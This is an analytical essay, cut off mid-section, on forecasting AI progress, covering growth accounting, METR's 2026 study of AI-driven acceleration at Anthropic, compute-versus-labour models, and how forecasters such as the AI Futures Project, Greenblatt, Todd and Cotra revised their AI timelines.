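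Growth that comes from using inputs harder can't continue for long, because machines can't run for more than 24 hours a day. Some kinds of input growth can't continue for long either, as Paul Krugman argued about Singapore in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), using growth accounts by Alwyn Young. Singapore's economy grew by 8.5% a year from 1966 to 1990, while the share of its people with jobs rose from 27% to 51% and investment rose from 11% of output to over 40%. Neither share could double again, so Krugman expected growth to slow.

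Singapore's growth did slow, but it still averaged about 6% a year from 2001 to 2010, partly because the country brought in large numbers of foreign workers. Krugman was right that one source of growth was running out, but he couldn't tell from the growth accounts how much of it Singapore would replace.

### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore is probably the best example of a forecaster using this method on a technology. In 1965, while he was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, his paper *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* plotted the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. That number had doubled about every year since 1959, reaching around 60. Moore extended the line for ten years and got 65,000 components for 1975. By his own later count, the industry managed nine of the ten doublings, so extrapolating six years of fast growth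 for another ten gave an answer within about a factor of two.

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore revisited the growth and split it into three sources. Chips had become larger, components had become smaller because manufacturers could print finer lines, and designers had found ways to waste less space between components, which Moore called "device and circuit cleverness". He credited larger chips and finer lines with roughly half of the growth and cleverness with the rest.

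Moore thought cleverness was nearly used up, because the newest memory chips, based on charge-coupled devices, packed their components so tightly that there was hardly any space left to save. Cleverness had contributed about half of each yearly doubling, so without it there would be one doubling every two years. He forecast that growth would slow to that rate by about 1980.

At the time, components per chip were still close to the old trend, so a test for a structural break would have found little. The lower rate turned out to be about right. Intel's main processor had 29,000 transistors in 1978 and 1.2 million in 1989, which is about one doubling every two years.

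Some of this was luck, because charge-coupled memories made too many errors and never sold well. Moore also had two advantages that AI forecasters mostly lack. A chip's component count is its area multiplied by the number of components per unit of area, so he had no weights to estimate. As a co-founder of Intel, he could also see designs that weren't yet on sale.

### What METR found at Anthropic

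The closest equivalent for AI is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, because METR's staff could also see unreleased products. They worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 of its staff. According to the extracts that Zvi quotes, they saw scores for internal models, training compute by type of work, headcount, spending on AI agents, and past gains in algorithmic efficiency. They also saw how much more of its chips' capacity Anthropic had learned to use, which is comparable to a factory running extra shifts.

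METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true acceleration because it also allows for doubts about the measure.

Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training runs ended between July and October. The evidence for the fastest growth is therefore the newest, and trend estimates are least reliable for the most recent data. Zvi points out that someone looking only at the released models could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos and no change in the growth rate.

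METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. That counts against one of Todd's suggested explanations for the jump at Mythos, an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. METR thinks most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's best guess as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, Anthropic's progress without this use of AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before the acceleration.

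Outsiders can't check this guess, since Anthropic removed the evidence behind it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say how much AI speeds up the company's research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too.

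METR also gives reasons why the 1.9 could be too high. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to grade, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like a bigger acceleration. If Anthropic's normal rate was 25% higher than the rate METR measured for that period, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The 1.9 could also be too low, because METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

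Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the best models from other companies. That would help explain why the best ECI score overall stayed on its existing trend in 2026 while Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed. However, a company that has caught up can't gain from catching up again, and METR's data include models from as late as October. METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. An acceleration of this size can also happen without help from AI, since the ECI's growth nearly doubled in 2024, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

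The cause of the acceleration matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automated research, rather than compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

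### Training compute and research compute

METR's finding about training compute leaves out experiments, which at OpenAI in 2024 used more compute than the final training runs. A company could keep the compute for its final runs on trend and still progress faster by running many more experiments.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano similarly find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it, and they leave open how much came from AI.

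These arguments are compatible with METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. They conflict with the 80% guess if research compute explains more than about a fifth of the extra speed and AI didn't cause that extra compute. Anthropic's total spending on compute reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, which fits the economists' view. But that spending includes inference for customers, whose demand was growing very fast, and the doubling came several months after progress had sped up. Monthly figures for Anthropic's research compute would help most, but they aren't public.

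*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute for training and experiments drives both model size and the discovery of better algorithms. In this model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. As a partial test, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose with training compute along nearly the same line in both families, even though the two developers used different algorithms.

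That result supports the link between training compute and horizons, but it can't show that better algorithms depend on compute for experiments. The paper says its assumption on this point is contestable. The assumption also rules out AI researchers continuing to speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. If METR is right about Anthropic, the model can be right only if research compute did speed up.

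### An invented example

Suppose that a developer's technology improves according to

technology = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour means all research work, by people and AI, and compute means research compute. All the numbers are invented. The growth rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 0.5 multiplies an input by e^0.5, or about 1.6, each year. The log growth of technology is therefore comparable to ECI points a year.

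At first labour grows at 0.5 and compute at 1.0. Then both speed up, labour to 1.2 and compute to 1.6.

| | Before | After | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour growth × 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.660 | 0.385 | 59% |
| Compute growth × 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.720 | 0.270 | 41% |
| Progress | 0.725 | 1.380 | 0.655 | 100% |

Progress is now 1.9 times as fast. But if compute growth falls back to 1.0 because the developer can't buy chips any faster, progress drops to 1.11, about 1.5 times the original rate. A forecast that progress will stay 1.9 times as fast therefore assumes that compute will keep growing nearly fivefold a year.

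The result depends on the weights, which nobody knows for AI research. This table uses the same growth rates with different weights on labour.

| Weight on labour | Speed-up | Share from labour | Speed-up if compute growth returns to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.7× | 33% | 1.2× |
| 0.55 | 1.9× | 59% | 1.5× |
| 0.80 | 2.1× | 82% | 1.9× |

If the forecaster gives labour a low weight, most of the speed-up disappears when compute stops growing, whereas with a high weight they could almost ignore compute. Two economists could therefore agree on every number for Anthropic's inputs and still disagree about what caused the acceleration.

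Even with known weights, labour's share isn't necessarily AI's share. If the developer keeps hiring people at the old rate and AI provides all the extra labour, AI directly accounts for 59% of the speed-up. But AI may also have caused some of the extra compute, for example because customers paid for AI models and the developer spent the revenue on chips. If AI caused half of the extra compute, its share rises to 79%, and if it caused all of it, to 100%. (The 79% is close to METR's guess only by coincidence.)

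The reverse argument is equally valid. AI labour runs on chips, and without enough of them the developer couldn't have used AI for so much research. Someone who asks what would have happened without the extra chips could therefore credit them with the whole speed-up too. The two answers add up to 200% because the speed-up needed both AI labour and chips. METR and the economists may disagree partly because they are answering different questions.

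Forecasters benefit more from knowing which input will stop accelerating than from knowing which one caused the earlier speedup. When compute growth returns to 1.0, progress falls to 1.5 times the original rate, regardless of who or what funded the chips.

### Can more labour make up for scarce compute?

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that a developer can always make up for a lack of compute with enough extra labour. Cotra uses the formula to calculate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be. She treats AI capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of algorithms. If training compute stays on its old trend and the overall rate of progress doubles, all the extra growth has to come from efficiency. If efficiency used to provide half the growth, it now has to improve three times as fast, and if it used to provide two thirds, 2.5 times as fast.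 Cotra widens this to two to three times because METR's estimates are uncertain.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important for finding better algorithms. If experiment compute stays on trend, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so four times as much labour only doubles the pace. Finding improvements two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

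Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The agreement with Cotra's figure is striking, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and Cotra says her figure could be far off. The agreement also depends on whether experiment compute stayed on its old trend, which Tadepalli disputes. If it did, making discovery 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times as much labour. If experiment compute is also 2.5 times what it would have been, it takes only 2.5 times as much labour.

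Compute may also be harder to replace than Cobb-Douglas assumes. Economists use a more general formula, called CES, in which they can set how easily one input replaces another. The setting is the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0 when the inputs are only useful in fixed proportions. With equal weights and ten times as much labour on the same compute, research output rises as follows:

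| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2× | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 1× |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could make discovery 2.5 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic's progress could then have doubled only if research compute had also grown faster or if something else, such as catching up, had contributed. So METR's 80% guess seems to require either that labour can replace compute fairly well or that some of the extra compute's effect is attributed to AI.

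Kwa (2026) tried to infer researchers' productivity from how much code they produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Under standard economic models, Kwa finds that coding agents alone must have made a researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. He notes that others at METR disagree and that nobody else has checked the mathematics.

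One reader of Kwa's note considered researchers who used to spend half their time on code and whose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could only double the amount of code they produce, because they would move all their time to the other work. An eightfold rise therefore means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the new code is worth less. Another reader described the second possibility from experience, saying they could now test more product ideas in code at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

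### Which inputs can keep accelerating?

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's chip supply for only a few years. It is therefore reasonable to run a calculation in which compute growth returns to its old rate, although when that would happen is uncertain.

Slower compute growth could slow AI progress more than the invented example implies. In AI, the residual corresponds to software progress, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind current estimates of it could change them by almost a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more as training compute increases. If so, software progress would also slow when compute growth slows, and a forecaster who accounted only for the direct effect of slower compute growth would still be too optimistic.

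AI labour is different because the models that do the research also get better as a result of it. Moore's designers couldn't get back the wasted space they had used up, whereas each improvement in AI might increase the amount of research that AI can do. But AI's contribution has to keep rising for progress to stay fast. In the invented example, AI adds 0.7 to labour growth, so it has to double the amount of research work every year on top of hiring. If its contribution levelled off, even at a very high level, labour growth would go back to 0.5. With compute growth also back at 1.0, progress would return to its original rate, leaving a higher level of technology but no lasting change in growth.

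Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, saying that AI's help must grow just to keep progress at twice the old speed. She also thinks that AI's help could grow much faster than that, and that simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR saw no sign that obstacles in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

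AI forecasters have already tried an argument like Moore's from 1975. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning could no longer expand so quickly. The reasoning was sound, but no slowdown had appeared by December 2026, perhaps because better pre-training was driving growth instead. Moore had to judge whether the gains from larger chips and finer lines would continue as before, and his analysis already included both. An AI forecaster also has to allow for sources of growth that the analysis doesn't yet include.

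Better data would at least show how much of the growth comes from compute. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic proposed in September that developers track how much compute they devote to AI research. If Anthropic published these figures for its own research back to 2024, outsiders could test Tadepalli's argument directly, without knowing which methods the company used.

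## How AI forecasters changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, forecasts AI progress with a model that resembles growth accounting. The model uses compute and research labour to estimate dates for various milestones. Since 2025 the group has explained most of its revisions in public, so outsiders can often tell whether a date moved because of new data or a change in the model.

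### The year in the title of AI 2027

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding at an AI company and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario describes one path that its writers considered likely, though many readers took 2027 as the group's forecast. Even the most likely single path can be improbable. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the story's assumption about what goals the AIs adopt.

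The most likely year for a milestone (the mode) can also come well before the median, the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 43% later or never. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. Distributions for AI milestones usually have this shape, because a future milestone can't arrive before now but could take decades.

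When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers reported a larger delay because they compared the old mode with a new median.

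The group also forecasts several milestones, which are easy to mix up:

- An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
- A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- AGI, in the group's usage, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

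| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

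### The later dates of December 2025

In December 2025 the group replaced its model. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast for a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder) moved from January 2027 under the old model to December 2031 under the new one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a rough breakdown of this five-year difference.

| Change | Added delay |
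|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New settings, mainly for how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments now need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this comes from time horizons (at 80% success) having grown more slowly than the old settings predicted. Most of the rest comes from fixing the model. The old version did not properly account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out, so if AI doubled the pace of research, software improved twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived.

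In April 2025, Lifland's own median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the 2027 and 2028 medians from the two versions of the model, because he thought the model might be missing something. He still makes a similar but smaller adjustment.

Capabilities have grown faster since 2024, so Kokotajlo had to choose which growth rate to extrapolate. His preferred model has time horizons growing faster than exponentially, but he also tried a plain exponential. This put the arrival of an automated coder in 2034 at the doubling time he was then using, and in 2030 at the recent rate of about one doubling every four months.

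Kokotajlo leaned towards thinking the fast growth was a temporary surge, probably caused by rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average, and thought it would more likely than not slow within a year or two.

### Three moves earlier in 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The group switched to METR's new task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo then shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. If growth is purely exponential, Kokotajlo's change cuts the time needed to reach any given horizon by 27%.

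Besides revising his estimate of the growth rate, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

The August update moved the dates only slightly but added two ways of estimating when an automated coder arrives. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

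months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow 19-fold, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. The doubling time is again the weakest input. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 with one model and 4 with another that they began using internally some months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, partly in deference to colleagues. With 3.5 months, he would have got November 2027.

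Kokotajlo became more confident because three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date, which he found striking. But he had chosen the settings for all three. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing but may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three people had each set up one method without seeing the others' answers.

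In August the group also decided that its forecasts would assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some members had already been assuming this, but for any who hadn't, the old and new dates aren't strictly comparable.

The biggest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimate that the pace of progress had nearly doubled with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Together, these imply that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%.

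They tried several ways of turning the surprise into a date for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only those runs of the existing model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
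| Extend researchers' own estimates of their uplift | mid-2028 |

The first method can make a forecast too extreme. If a model gives an observation a probability below 4%, the few runs that match it are ones in which several settings happened to take extreme values, and those runs also predict extreme results for the following months. This is reasonable if the observation is accurate, but the true acceleration may be lower. METR's range for it starts at 1.3, where AI's contribution would be only about 1.24. A forecaster who allowed for this uncertainty would arrive at a date between the August date and February 2027. When the group also required the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

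The other methods don't depend on these rare runs, and most still give a date in 2027, but they all extend rates measured over a short recent period, so the end-of-sample problem applies. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They say the modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusion.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them are making a change they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. A forecaster could have made both mistakes by moving too little in the summer and too much in November.

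### How the group graded its own scenario

The group can also forecast by comparing actual progress with the many numerical predictions in *AI 2027*. If progress continues at a steady fraction of the scenario's pace, the remaining events should arrive correspondingly later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that fraction at about 65%.

In the scenario, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence follows about a year later. At 65% of that pace, AI would take over coding after 32 months, at the end of 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in the middle of 2029.

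The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. They grouped them into categories and averaged over the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the category average the better indicator, which gives a category with one prediction as much weight as a category with ten. At 84%, however, AI would take over coding in May 2027, seven months earlier than at 65%.

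*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. There are two estimates of progress on METR's 80% time horizon, 104% and 66% of the predicted pace, because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error and didn't show a path that the forecasting model produced.

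The worst result was for the speed-up that AI gives to software research. The blog Second Thoughts objects that the speed-up reached only 17% of its predicted value, while the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Naam similarly complains that benchmark gains outpace useful work. Part of the shortfall arose because the scenario started from an estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025 that the group later lowered.

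By July 2026 the group thought the pace was more like 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70 to 90%. It attributes the July figure to new data. But by August it had also stopped counting some old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. These probably included the SWE-bench miss, in which case part of the later increase came from changing what it graded. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research, the area in which the scenario had done worst in February, was five months ahead of the scenario.

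### Forecasters who expected the old trend to return

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, also doubted the fast trend. At the start of 2025, he had thought METR's 50% time horizon might reach 8 hours by the summer, but GPT-5 came out in August at a little over 2 hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

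Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, but thought the data were consistent with a single jump with OpenAI's o3 and ordinary growth afterwards. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. Growth at that rate from GPT-5's horizon on METR's newer suite gives a horizon of just under 10 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated Mythos's horizon to be at least 16 hours.

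One reader asked whether he was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model more than an impressive one. In 2026 Greenblatt revised his forecast in the other direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts faster progress that year and reports that he had underestimated time horizons on programming tasks that are easy to check. He had expected them to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long.

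The largest set of scored forecasts comes from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) answer the same questions about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026.

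| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | most people: 4% | 5.7% |
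| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

(FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains competitive programming problems.)

Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were much too low, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast may have been too high only on revenue, where his median for frontier companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

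He also describes a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. The simpler one is that he thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, going from 2% to 4% takes nearly as much extra capability as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as much as going from 10% to 12%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will make a forecast that is far too low.

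The other reason is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or growth would return to the old rate, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. Growth stayed on the faster trend, so his forecasts were too low.

Shrinking an estimate towards the average helps with countries' growth rates, but when only two outcomes are likely, a forecast halfway between them will miss both. Over 21 months, a horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 8-fold, and one that doubles every 3.5 months grows 64-fold. The halfway forecast, measured in doublings, is about 23-fold, which is too low by a factor of 2.8 if the fast trend continues and too high by the same factor if growth follows the slower trend.

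If the two outcomes were equally likely, Todd's halfway forecasts were reasonable and the miss is only weak evidence against them, but he may have had reason to think the fast trend more likely. He now says he also gave too little weight to further acceleration. When a forecaster is unsure which of two trends will hold, an interval that covers both is probably more useful than the number in the middle. By Todd's count, three of his five formal LEAP forecasts were within his intervals, and the other two were too slow.

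### Bio Anchors and one wrong growth rate

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as Bio Anchors, with a median of about 2050 for AI that transforms the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the compute needed to train such an AI from several comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation in a human brain. She then projected when a developer would have that much "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023 by letting AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

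Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the forecast six years later, using a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. The first figure in the table's middle column follows from the other two.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

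The forecast growth rates for algorithms and training compute were both too low. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap and training compute for the rest. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but they did not account for training runs getting longer. Two years earlier, OpenAI had overestimated the growth of training compute by assuming the boom would continue.

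A rough calculation shows the size of the error. Astral Codex Ten puts AGI about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute above the 2020 level. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance in 22 years, by 2042, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it in 12, by 2032. This leaves out everything else in the models, but Crox got a similar answer, 2030, when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model.

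Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a single study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't directly measure and optimise for something that doesn't exist yet. That adjustment accounts for about a third of her error on algorithms. The rest came from relying on the study, which measured progress on a task that had become easy. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks.

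Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that such a complicated model might depend on one or two loosely estimated numbers. Marius Hobbhahn noted that she had entered important rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the result look too certain. The model gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive as early as forecasters now typically expect.

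Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so it is too early to say that the date of 2050 was wrong. The review mostly compares an old forecast with newer ones, which may also be wrong. But the forecast's growth rates can be checked against data, and they were clearly too low. Cotra also revised her own forecast quickly, moving her median to 2040 by 2022.

### Could anyone have predicted the revisions?

As with estimates of potential growth, repeated revisions in the same direction would suggest slow learning, and frequent reversals would suggest overreaction.

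The AI Futures Project has listed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI over the years. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier four times, from 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, then later about three times, to December 2030, and then earlier three times in 2026. Lifland's moved earlier five times between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, then later twice, and then earlier three times. For each forecaster, seven of the nine revisions after the first went in the same direction as the one before.

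This is weak evidence of slow learning. A fair coin would produce seven or more matches out of nine about 9% of the time. The two records also aren't independent, because the men work together and use the same model. Merging or splitting some of the smaller moves would also change the count.

Much of the late 2025 shift to later dates came from fixing the model, so it is weak evidence of how either man responds to news about AI. Some of Lifland's early revisions probably came from learning about the subject. He says that in 2021 he allowed for the possibility that people who work on AI safety tend to expect AI too soon, and that he later revised his forecast partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines.

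A median date can also move later even when the forecaster hasn't made a mistake. Suppose she always gives AGI a 13% chance of arriving in the next year (an invented number). Her median is then always five years away, so it moves one year later with each year that AGI doesn't arrive. Anyone could predict these revisions, but her forecasts are still sound because the small delays balance the chance of a sudden arrival. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in late 2022 and about five years away in January 2026, so the date moved more than three years later while its distance hardly changed.

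Greenblatt became more cautious after GPT-5 and then reversed in 2026, which looks more like overreaction. But a forecaster who responds sensibly to noisy data will also reverse himself fairly often, and two revisions are too few to tell whether he overreacted.

Forecasters also moved in different directions. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions, the median date for the first general AI system moved from around 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. By then Kokotajlo and Lifland had begun to move their dates earlier. Both sides could have read the evidence correctly, because the Metaculus question also requires the AI to assemble a model car using a robot, and someone could become more optimistic about AI research while becoming less optimistic about robots. The Metaculus median can also move without anyone changing their mind, because people join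 and leave the site.

These forecasters are hard to judge mainly because there are very few independent outcomes. None of the milestones has arrived, so nobody can calculate a forecast error for the dates. Most of the benchmark questions Todd reviewed depend on whether the faster trend of 2024 continued through 2025 and 2026, which it did. If it had ended in early 2025, his halfway forecasts would probably have been too high on many of them, and the superforecasters might have looked best. Even hundreds of questions about one 18-month period may show little more than how well a panel's members forecast that period.

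The forecasts of November 2026 will add one more outcome at best. They all rely heavily on METR's study, so they will probably be right or wrong together. They also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies or governments slow AI development in 2027, a missed date won't show that Lifland and colleagues were wrong.

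## Testing economic trend estimators on AI data

Much of the disagreement among AI forecasters is about how much weight to give recent growth. A backtest can compare forecasting rules that weight it differently by applying each rule at several past dates, using only the data up to each date, and checking the forecasts against what happened next. The ECI is the most convenient AI series for this because it puts every leading model since GPT-4 on one scale, but that is less than four years of data.

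### A backtest on record scores

The test starts with four models that set records: GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2), Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 (130.0), o1 in December 2024 (142.7) and GPT-5 in August 2025 (150.0). These scores come from Epoch AI's table of September 2026. On each of the last three release dates, a forecaster could have extended the past year's growth in the best score, the average yearly growth since GPT-4, or something in between:

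estimate = long average + gain × (past year's growth − long average)

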